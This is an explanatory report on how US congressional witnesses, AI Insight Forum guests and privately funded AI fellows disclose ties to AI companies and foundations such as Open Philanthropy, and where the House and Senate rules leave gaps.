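# Disclosure of industry and funder ties in US AI policy testimony and advice

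## What hearing witnesses and forum guests must disclose to Congress

Committees in the United States Congress depend on outside experts, including company executives, professors and think-tank researchers, to explain what AI systems can do and what the law should do about them. Whoever pays these experts often has a stake in the answer. An AI company can gain or lose from a licensing rule. A foundation that has spent years funding work on the dangers of AI also has a stake, because a strict law would advance its cause and a lax one would set it back.

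An adviser has a conflict of interest when their money, job or loyalties could bias their advice, whether or not they do. Disclosure means telling the person who receives the advice, or the public, about such a tie. Recusal means the adviser steps aside, and a ban forbids the tie or keeps people who have it from advising. The House relies on disclosure for hearing witnesses. Recusal would make little sense for them, since committees often invite witnesses because of the companies they run.

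Whether a tie existed, whether anyone disclosed it and whether it changed the advice are separate questions. Where a tie is disclosed also matters. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, posts many of its grants on its website. Anyone who looks there can learn that it funds a particular think tank, but a member of Congress with five minutes to question a witness has probably not looked.

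### The House rule

House Rule XI, clause 2(g)(5), the "Truth-in-Testimony" rule, specifies what nongovernmental witnesses must file when they testify to a House committee. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) gives the version in force in the 119th Congress (2025–2026).

Witnesses must attach a curriculum vitae to their written testimony and list any federal grants or contracts, and any contracts, grants or payments from a foreign government, from the past 36 months. They must state the amount of each, along with the source of any federal money and the country that any foreign money came from. This duty also covers money received by an organisation the witness represents, but only if the money relates to the subject of the hearing. Witnesses must also disclose whether they are a fiduciary of any organisation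 with an interest in that subject. "Fiduciary" has a broad meaning here that includes directors, officers and advisors.

The committee must put all of this online 24 hours before the witness appears, "to the extent practicable", and no later than one day afterwards. A committee can therefore comply without publishing the form until after the hearing. Committees may also require more disclosure than the House does, but neither Natural Resources nor Foreign Affairs has added a requirement that covers private American money. Natural Resources makes witnesses disclose litigation that involves the federal government, and Foreign Affairs makes them disclose foreign money that they are still negotiating.

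The House developed the rule in stages, according to the notes in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. In 1997 it rewrote an older clause on written testimony to encourage committees to collect CVs and disclosures of certain interests. In 2011 it told committees to post the disclosures online. In January 2015 it added payments from foreign governments and limited disclosure to the subject of the hearing. On January 4, 2021, it added the question about fiduciary posts, included foreign grants, replaced a reporting period counted in calendar years with a flat 36 months, and set the 24-hour target for publication. In January 2025 the House readopted its previous rules with specific amendments, as the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*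 records, and the disclosure clause kept its 2021 wording.

The 2015 change followed a *New York Times* investigation, which found that foreign governments had given millions of dollars to Washington think tanks whose experts then advised Congress. Representative Jackie Speier, a California Democrat, proposed that witnesses disclose such money. AI companies and the foundations that worry about them were not a concern at the time, and the rule's wording still reflects that.

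### What a witness can leave out

Suppose a think tank researcher testifies on AI safety. A private American foundation has given the think tank several million dollars for AI work, and the think tank also holds a federal contract and a foreign-government grant, both for AI research. The researcher sits on the governing body of an AI company and owns some of its shares. The rule treats these ties very differently, and the result depends partly on whether the researcher speaks for the think tank or as an individual.

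| Tie | If the witness represents the think tank | If the witness testifies as an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's grant to the think tank | Nothing to report | Nothing to report |
| Seat on the AI company's governing body | Must report being a fiduciary | Must report being a fiduciary |
| Think tank's federal contract for AI research | Amount and source | Nothing to report |
| Think tank's foreign-government grant for AI research | Amount and country | Nothing to report |
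| Witness's own shares in the AI company | Nothing to report | Nothing to report |

The rule does not cover shares or private money from inside the United States, whatever the amount. The first row would therefore be the same if the AI company, rather than the foundation, had given the think tank its millions. The rule does cover a paid advisory post with an AI company, because its definition of a fiduciary includes the word "advisor", but the witness need not state the fee.

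A similar case came before the House Science Committee on June 22, 2023. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence*, the official record of that hearing, lists Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, as a witness. RAND received Open Philanthropy grants that year, and for part of 2023 Matheny was a trustee of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. The rule did not require him to mention the grants, but it did require him to report the trusteeship if he already held it on the day of the hearing. Another witness, Shahin Farshchi, was a general partner at the investment firm Lux Capital and did not have to list the firm's holdings on the form.

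Forms from two AI hearings in June 2025 illustrate what members receive. Linda Miller's (2025) *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*, submitted to the House Oversight Committee before a hearing on the government's use of AI, lists about $3.4 million in federal money from seven agencies. The entries range from $134,720 from the Treasury to $1,692,664 from the Department of Housing and Urban Development. Miller co-founded the company Tracklight, and the form names two other organisations, Program Integrity Alliance and Audient Group. The rule worked here as its drafters intended, because members about to hear advice on how agencies should use AI could see which agencies had paid the adviser.

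The president of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded, and a fellow of the R Street Institute testified at the same hearing, according to the U.S. House of Representatives record. Neither had to name their employer's private donors on the disclosure form, but both had to report the exact amount of any federal grant to their employer that concerned the hearing's subject, even a small one.

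The day before, Asad Ramzanali had filled in a different form, *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (Ramzanali, 2025), for an Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on AI in communications. He gave the entity he represented as "self" and wrote "N/A" under federal and foreign money. His written statement, *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (Ramzanali, 2025), opens with his post as director of AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a centre at Vanderbilt University. There is no sign that he broke any rule. Because he represented only himself, he did not have to disclose any federal AI grants that Vanderbilt held, even though his testimony identified him by his post there.

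The Energy and Commerce form has another weakness. For fiduciary posts it offers a yes box and a no box, with no line for the organisation's name. That satisfies the House rule, which requires a witness to disclose only "whether" he or she holds such a post. On this form, a director of an AI company and an adviser to a small charity with views on broadband would leave the same tick. The CV may fill the gap, if the witness put the post on it and somebody reads that far. (In one respect the committee goes beyond the rule: it wants grants and contracts back to January 2020, well over 36 months.)

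The practice of testifying in a personal capacity, as an individual and not for an employer, predates AI hearings. The fullest account is *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. A spokesman for the House Rules Committee told POGO that the duty to disclose depends on the wording of the invitation, and that an expert invited as an individual need not disclose the employer's funding. By wording the invitation, the committee therefore decides, perhaps without thinking about it, how much the public will learn about the employer.

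Witnesses from the Brookings Institution testified seven times before the Foreign Affairs Committee between 2016 and 2018 and stated that they spoke only for themselves. In all but one case, they still answered "yes" to the question about foreign money and linked to Brookings's donor reports, which was arguably more than they had to disclose. POGO objected that the reports give donations in broad ranges, although the rule calls for amounts, and that members still introduced these witnesses by their Brookings titles.

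The witness also decides what counts as "related to the subject matter". POGO estimated that the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, took at least $2.6 million from foreign governments in 2017–2018, and found that none of its witnesses had disclosed any foreign funding to the three committees under review. If "related" is read narrowly, some of those witnesses may have been correct to disclose nothing. For example, a hearing on reform of the National Security Council is not about the United Arab Emirates, though the Emirates gave the Atlantic Council at least $1 million in 2017 and would have cared about the outcome. The word is even harder to apply to AI, because a single hearing can cover chips, weapons and jobs.

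One of the Council's fellows, Naz Durakoglu, testified in 2017 on democracy in Turkey while a Turkish government agency was among the Council's donors. The Council told POGO that she had not known of the money when she filled in the form and had worked in a group that received no Turkish funding. When she tried to correct the form, subcommittee staff told her that a correction was unnecessary and could not be made. The committee did not learn of the tie in time, but nothing suggests that it affected her testimony.

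### Compliance and penalties

POGO read every publicly available disclosure form from nongovernmental witnesses who testified before three House committees in 2016–2018. At the Foreign Affairs Committee, about 10 percent of these witnesses had not filed a form, and 77 percent had filed one that reported no relevant foreign money. At Armed Services, about 77 percent had no form online. At Appropriations, about 26 percent had not filed. Seven Appropriations witnesses, or 4 percent, reported foreign funding, and only three of them gave the required details.

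These numbers are old, and they come from committees that POGO chose for their foreign and military business. They also combine failures by witnesses with failures by committee staff. The Armed Services Committee admitted that it had not posted all the forms it received, and it put at least three online after POGO called, so staff were responsible for some of its 77 percent. Reporters at the Investigative Reporting Workshop, a nonprofit newsroom that built a database of forms from 2011 to 2018, found similar disorder. Some forms were mislabeled, some were listed under the wrong witness, and some changed well after the hearing. Nobody seems to have done a comparable count for AI hearings under the 2021 version of the rule.

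A witness who leaves something out may face consequences beyond criticism from a member on the House floor, which POGO said was the only penalty. Miller's form carries a warning that knowingly giving the committee false material information, or knowingly concealing material information, is a federal crime. Members have also used the form against witnesses. The Investigative Reporting Workshop recounts that in 2019 Representative Mark Meadows accused Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, of lying on his. Some committees may also exclude a witness who submits no written statement, according to the Congressional Research Service.

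The criminal warning covers only deliberate falsehoods on matters within the form's scope. It doesn't apply to a witness who omits a private grant that the form never mentions, or who takes a defensible view of what is "related". The House has also made it hard to challenge a bill over a faulty disclosure. Only a member of the committee that reported the bill can raise the point of order, and only if the committee mishandled a timely objection. Many AI hearings concern no bill, so this challenge is unavailable. A House resolution of November 2021 would have barred witnesses who knowingly failed to make certain disclosures, according to the bill tracker Legilist, but the House never adopted it.

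The think tanks told POGO that they keep their work independent of donors. Brookings added that no donor supplied more than 5 percent of its funding and that foreign governments together supplied less than 10 percent. This may well be true, but Speier's argument for the 2015 change holds either way. She granted that the money might not distort anyone's testimony and still wanted members to be able to judge for themselves. The same reasoning applies to a grant from an AI company or Open Philanthropy. It is hard to see why a member would need to know about $134,720 from the US Treasury but not about a private gift many times larger.

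### The Senate

The House rule applies only to House committees. POGO reported that the Senate had no similar rule and urged the Senate to adopt one. The Senate still had no chamber-wide rule in 2023, when it held many of its best-known AI hearings, and it appears not to have adopted one since. A Senate committee can write its own requirement, and any senator can ask witnesses who funds their work, but otherwise disclosure is up to the witness.

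Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, testified in both chambers within three months. The Truth-in-Testimony rule applied to him at the House Science hearing in June 2023, but not at the Senate hearing on September 19, where he appeared with Jeff Alstott of RAND.

Senate witnesses sometimes acknowledge funders in their testimony. In written testimony for a Senate hearing on March 8, 2023, Matheny (2023) included a footnote stating that the opinions were his alone and not those of RAND or of "any of the sponsors of its research". The footnote did not name those sponsors.

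### The AI Insight Forums

In the autumn of 2023, the Senate's most prominent discussion of AI took place outside committee hearings. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, hosted nine closed meetings for senators, called the AI Insight Forums, between September 13 and December 6. His co-hosts were Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Schumer argued that traditional committee hearings could not keep up with the technology.

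Fortune (2023) put the total number of forum guests at 165. The best record of who they were is Gabby Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023), which the website Tech Policy Press updated during the series. Of the 108 people who attended the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. After seven forums, 127 people had attended, 13 of whom represented labour unions.

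On those figures, industry was the largest group but not a majority. The categories reflect only the guest's employer, so a think tank falls under civil society whoever funds it. Several guests worked for firms that represent or advise clients, but the guest list doesn't identify those clients. Stuart Ingis, for example, came as chairman of the law firm Venable, and Michèle Flournoy as managing partner of the consultancy WestExec Advisors.

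The ninth forum, on national security, leaned furthest towards industry. Its 21 guests included the chief executives of Palantir, Anduril, Shield AI, Scale AI and Booz Allen Hamilton, which all sell to the military or intelligence agencies. Gabby Miller counted two civil-society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, and one union as counterweights to industry. Schumer put the first questions to Eric Schmidt, one of only two people who attended more than one forum. Schmidt and most of the technology executives called for more government money for AI, and firms pressed the Pentagon to become a better customer.

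The sessions had no public gallery, but Schumer's office published written statements from guests. The Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* identifies each author by job and employer. No rule required guests to disclose more, because the forums were not House hearings and the Senate had no disclosure rule that could have applied to them. A guest could advise senators on AI legislation without telling them about shares, clients, donors or grants. This hardly matters for the head of Palantir, whose job title makes the interest obvious. It matters more for an investor with a wide portfolio, or for the head of a nonprofit that depends on one or two large donors.

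Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that technology billionaires could lobby senators in private, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked why Congress would take advice from monopolists and shut the public out. Axios (2023) reported that more than 70 artists who work with generative AI wrote to Schumer that companies were doing most of the talking. Schumer replied in a floor speech that the group was "balanced and diverse" and included ethicists, academics, unions and civil-rights organisations as well as technology companies. The organisers also argued that the guests were one another's competitors and critics, and that meeting in private kept the discussion serious. Guests at the second forum ranged from the investor Marc Andreessen to Max Tegmark, a prominent voice on AI risk. One participant described that forum to VentureBeat as a constructive exchange in good faith.

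The argument from rivalry has some merit, because a critic who knows another guest's interest can raise it on the spot, which can be more effective than a disclosure form on file. At the fifth forum, Yaël Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League brought up reports that Adobe had sold AI-generated images of the war in Gaza, with an Adobe director in the room. At the ninth, when executives asked the government to "make big bets on AI", the union president Matthew Biggs answered that these were billions in taxpayers' money and needed strict oversight.

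This works only if someone present has both the knowledge and a reason to use it. In the national security session, most guests wanted the same thing, and by Gabby Miller's account they spent little time on whether the government should buy more military AI at all. Young, one of the hosts, said in late November that he had seen little disagreement about the role of government and had expected more. Without a transcript, outsiders cannot tell whether the guests found common ground or already shared it when they were invited.

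Schumer opened the eighth forum, on catastrophic risk, by asking the seventeen guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they would give to an AI catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned of such risks, said afterwards that several people had answered zero and that they were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest. This is one guest's impression of a private meeting, and the cause could run the other way, since people who see no danger in AI are the most likely to invest in it. A high estimate from a nonprofit whose donors fear catastrophe would deserve the same scrutiny. To check the pattern, a senator would have needed to know what each guest owned and who funded their work, but guests did not have to disclose either.

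## Congressional AI staff paid by outside funders

Members of Congress rely on their staff to assess what witnesses and forum guests tell them and to turn it into bills. By the autumn of 2023, some of the staff doing this for AI were fellows who worked full-time in congressional offices while outside organisations paid them. Congress has taken in fellows for decades, but two programmes attracted attention that year because they sent AI specialists to offices working on AI law. Open Philanthropy had financed one, and AI companies had paid for part of the other.

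### How a fellowship works

Open Philanthropy described how it would select and place fellows in 2021, when it advertised for its first group. Applicants sent a CV, essays and a statement of motivation, which Open Philanthropy reviewed with help from outside advisers. Those seeking congressional placements then had three weeks of full-time training in Washington and three weeks of interviews with offices. The programme helped candidates find promising offices and introduced them to hiring managers, but candidates had to secure their own placements. Each placement lasted 12 months, with a possible second term. The expected work included briefing members, preparing for hearings, building coalitions and drafting legislation.

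Fellows are scarce, so they often have a choice of office. Open Philanthropy noted that in 2019, 100 offices wanted one of the 30 congressional fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). A programme that advises candidates on where to apply can therefore affect which offices get an expert, even if it never assigns fellows to offices.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022, now runs this programme in much the same way. Its notice for the 2027 Horizon Fellowship offers one to two years of funding for posts in Congress, executive agencies and think tanks. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*, an entry in a grants database, lists pay of $113,000 a year, plus $15,000 for health care.

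The congressional office supervises the fellow's work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, which can keep paying them. The House and Senate permit fellows under their own rules rather than the Act, although Politico wrote that the Act also lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill.

### What offices must report

In 1977 the House banned "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that supplements a member's official budget, and its ethics committee soon extended the ban to donated labour. The committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. Under the manual, an office should not assign a fellow duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, other than through the knowledge the fellow gains.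 In one of its examples, the Science Committee may accept a scientist on loan from a drug company that still pays her, if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

The manual says a sponsor should be willing to confirm its role in writing, but it does not tell the office to file that confirmation. In *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, Tim Stretton told a House committee during the pandemic that the House kept no records on fellows.

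The Senate requires more. Rule XLI, in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, applies to anyone paid from outside the federal government who works for a Senate office at least eight hours a week for more than four weeks. The supervisor, usually a senator, must report the source and amount of that pay when the person starts, at the end of each quarter and when the person leaves. The reporting form, the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), states that the Senate will make the report public. A full-time fellow who stays longer than 90 days must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

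However, the form requires fellows to name only the organisation that pays them, not that organisation's donors. POGO's 2018 investigation, *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, describes an Asian American political institute whose fellowship sponsors included Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute. Its fellows correctly named only the political institute on their forms. By the same logic, a Horizon fellow need only name Horizon, and an AAAS fellow only AAAS.

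The fellow's own investments can also go unreported. Fellows must file a financial disclosure report only if their pay reaches a threshold, which the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) put at $132,552 for that year. A fellow earning $113,000 who came from an AI company and kept some shares would probably not have to list them.

Many Senate offices have not filed the required forms. POGO compared AAAS's alumni directory with the Senate's files for 2008–2018 and found at least one of the two forms for only 42 percent of 230 Senate placements. Of the 442 supervisors' reports the Senate received between April 2016 and July 2018, about 14 percent left out the source of the pay. Anyone who wanted to read the forms had to go to the Senate Office of Public Records in person. These figures predate the AI programmes, and nobody seems to have repeated the count for AI fellows.

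Congress has stricter disclosure rules for privately funded travel than for salaries paid by outside organisations. A House or Senate aide who accepts a trip from a company or other private sponsor must file a public report that names the sponsor and gives the cost. In the House, there may be no public record when an outside organisation pays an aide's salary, even for a full year.

### The Horizon fellows

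Politico drew wide attention to Horizon on October 13, 2023, with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first cohort.

Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who worked with Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow, though Young's specialised in biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who with Josh Hawley had just proposed a licensing regime for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

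Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies were both financial and personal. It gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. In 2016, Sam Altman of OpenAI led a $50 million investment in Asana, a software company that Dustin Moskovitz co-founded and was running at the time. OpenAI and Asana later shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who handled AI policy at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, its chief executive.

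Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, did not dispute these ties. He said that the OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no equity, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the foundation or its grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved the stake, then worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He could no longer profit personally from it, but the charity would still have more to give away if Anthropic prospered.

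Levine also said that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were its consultants. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 advertisement, in which Open Philanthropy wrote that outside advisers would "help us" evaluate applications and that it would have to agree to any renewal. Perhaps "us" meant the consultants, but an applicant would still have thought that Open Philanthropy was choosing the fellows.

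### The AAAS cohort

Bordelon (2023) revealed the second programme on December 3, 2023, in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, which reported on six new AI fellows from AAAS. Five had doctorates and two had worked at big technology firms. They went to the offices of Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly, and to the Senate Banking Committee. Heinrich and Rounds now had fellows from both programmes.

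Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the money, according to AAAS. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. Horizon contributed $150,000, which its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described as leftover general funds.

The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised its chief executive and was a strategic adviser to OpenAI. At a dinner in July, Mundie told Sudip Parikh, the head of AAAS, that Congress would have no AI specialists from the society until September 2024 unless AAAS acted sooner. Mundie then approached friends who ran technology companies and contributed a little of his own money. AAAS had the programme running within about two months. Mundie said he had acted entirely on his own initiative, and OpenAI said he had not acted on its behalf. Microsoft declined to comment.

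| | Horizon fellowship | AAAS AI cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it | Open Philanthropy | Craig Mundie, adviser to Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Who paid at the start | Open Philanthropy, nearly $3 million | Five AI companies, about 35%; foundations, nonprofits and individuals, the rest |
| What the funders had at stake | Policy on catastrophic risk; main donor had invested in Anthropic | The companies' own business |
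| Who chose the fellows | Horizon's founders, first as Open Philanthropy consultants | AAAS |
| Funders' say over the office | None, according to Open Philanthropy | None, according to AAAS |
| Payer a Senate form would name | Horizon | AAAS |

Open Philanthropy provided a larger share of the money than the companies did and had specific goals for AI policy, though the companies' stake is easier to see. In both cases a nonprofit was the intermediary between the funder and the Senate office. The arrangement was unusual for AAAS, whose main fellowship gets most of its money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. Google and OpenAI said they had never given to the society before.

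### Fellows and their funders' issues

Stretton, who ran POGO's work on congressional oversight, objected to both programmes. He told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests, or draft laws or educate members where those funders might gain. He compared the AAAS cohort to Banking Committee staff paid by big banks.

The Senate Ethics Manual, as quoted in POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, already bars fellows from working on issues related to the interest of the "company or industry" that funds them. Whether this bars an AI fellow from AI policy depends on who counts as the funder. AAAS is a scientific society and Horizon says it takes no policy positions, so a fellow working on AI would not obviously serve the interest of either. If their donors count as funders, the rule clearly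 covers Microsoft. Open Philanthropy is a less certain case because a foundation is neither a company nor an industry, although the manual also tells senators to avoid any appearance of conflict with a private sponsor.

Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship does not pursue policy goals, test applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. AAAS likewise said that no company could influence who became a fellow or where they went. These replies address a charge that funders place loyalists in congressional offices, but they do not fully answer Stretton's objection. That objection would apply even to fellows chosen at random, because they would still know who was paying.

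Horizon recruits people for their knowledge of AI and biotechnology, so applying Stretton's rule strictly would keep them off the subjects they know best. Stretton responded to this concern in his House testimony, arguing that fellowships exist to educate the fellow, not to provide free labour. The rules define fellowships that way, but education is not the main reason offices want fellows. A Wyden aide told Bordelon that offices were "woefully underfunded and understaffed", particularly on technology, and called fellowships an essential way to recruit experts.

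In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions. House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015, according to a Brookings count that POGO cites. Travis Moore, a former aide to Representative Henry Waxman, recalled that nobody in Congress could answer his questions about a cybersecurity bill, so he took them to a big technology company. The experience made him "deeply uncomfortable", and he founded TechCongress, which has placed fellows since 2016.

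TechCongress began with money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, but by late 2023 it had gone two years without corporate funding and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford. It also sought generalists, and Moore said that an applicant who wanted to work only on AI was a red flag. This reduces the risk that a fellow will serve one donor's cause, though foundations have causes too. The program doesn't give Congress lasting expertise, however. Two-thirds of its fellows wanted to stay on, but just under a third could. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made the same criticism of fellowships in general, because most fellows leave within a year or two.

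David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from" rather than a ban. He thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the ties to Open Philanthropy and AI companies. Horizon's website listed its fellows and their backgrounds, and Politico learned there that Blumenthal's fellow had worked at OpenAI. However, Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from it.

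The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had fellows in two House offices, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Zach Graves, who heads the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, called the corporate logos "very problematic" and almost certainly unethical. This was the harshest criticism of any arrangement in the two articles, although this arrangement was also the most open about its funders.

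### Did the fellows change the agenda, or a bill?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, were more concerned about what Congress would neglect than about ethics forms. They argued that Open Philanthropy's network was pushing senators to focus on speculative catastrophes rather than biased systems, misinformation and threats to privacy. Raji added that licences for advanced AI would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in the December article that technology firms had long used their money to gain an advantage.

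Levine answered that Open Philanthropy also funds people who do not share its fears, and that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies while sparing smaller ones. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licences, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had said in June 2023 that they looked like "picking winners", so a fellow could hardly have served both companies on that question.

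The programme's recruiting partly supports Raji's argument. Open Philanthropy said in an August 2022 document that it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Such wording can attract like-minded applicants without any test of belief. However, the Washington Examiner acknowledged in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a critical article from late 2025, that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and burdensome regulation.

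Politico's articles document the fellows' placements and access. Photographs from the closed AI Insight Forum in September 2023 showed at least two Horizon fellows there, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich. The October article's claim that fellows appeared to be helping to write AI bills rests largely on Open Philanthropy's description of the job, which was written before the fellows were placed. Neither article identifies a clause that a fellow added, removed or rewrote, at a funder's request or otherwise.

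Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was working on the licensing plan, but said Blumenthal made his own decisions and put consumers before industry. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised its fellow, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom it had since hired, had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes provisions on AI research. Rounds's office did not respond.

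POGO found stronger evidence of sponsor influence in a report by Robert Bartolo, whom the engineers' group IEEE-USA sponsored in Senator Bob Casey's office in 2014–2015. Bartolo described trying to work parts of a clean-vehicles bill into other legislation, and the bill closely resembled IEEE-USA's published recommendations. This doesn't prove the sponsor changed anything, since Casey may have wanted the same policy anyway.

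The nearest equivalent for AI concerns export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists favour. According to the Washington Examiner, Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee credited her with work "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for top chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Many national security hawks in Congress want such controls for their own reasons, so a fellow's presence is weak evidence of the bill's origin.

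### From Congress to the agencies

In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote to the Departments of Commerce and Transportation, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation about their use of the IPA to take on staff paid by outside funders, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* noted that agencies had completed the more than 100 tasks in President Biden's AI executive order after hiring only 150 people for AI roles.

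Cruz suspected that borrowed fellows had filled the gap, and claimed that large AI companies were steering policy from the inside. The numbers alone cannot show that, and in one of the letters, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, Cruz acknowledged that agencies could also have paused other projects or given existing employees more work.

Records about the hiring of Ben Buchanan, which the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, became public in April 2026. Buchanan joined the Biden White House from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was a White House official at the time and hired him through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. Buchanan later helped design the controls on chip exports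 to China, which Anthropic in 2025 urged the Trump administration to keep.

The records establish the tie, but also show that Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and benefits and the federal government reimbursed it monthly. Taxpayers therefore paid for his White House work, unlike that of a Horizon fellow in the Senate. Anthropic's letter came after the policy it supported. The *Examiner* itself cautioned that ties to CSET did not mean CSET's donors dictated anyone's views. Buchanan said that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts.

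Horizon has kept growing. It has more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Opportunity Desk (2026), a website that lists fellowships. The Washington Examiner reported that by late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon in tax filings for 2022–2024. The largest donor was Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, with $11.8 million. Another $14 million, nearly half the total, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hold money for donors and pass it on at their suggestion. The filings do not name those donors. A Senate office would not have to find out who they were either, because the form that the Senate issued in January 2025 still requires only the name of the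 organisation that pays the fellow.

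## RAND, Open Philanthropy and the 2023 executive order on AI

Some Horizon fellows worked at RAND, which also advised the White House directly. In 2023 its researchers supplied text for President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND, a nonprofit that dates from just after the Second World War, does much of its work for federal agencies. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, and Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist working on AI, had both come to RAND from Biden's White House.

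### From the first gift to the order

In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. He put it into a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers could use, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*.

On April 19 Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that about 40 congressional staff from both parties already had it. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". Politico published these details that October in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email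 and said Alstott had wanted the plan kept private because it was not final. The plan had already reached congressional aides who might turn it into law, though people do hold back drafts because they are unfinished.

On September 19, Alstott publicly warned a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that AI could help a lone attacker cause a pandemic. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony he had heard "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". On the same day, Anthropic announced that Matheny was one of the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

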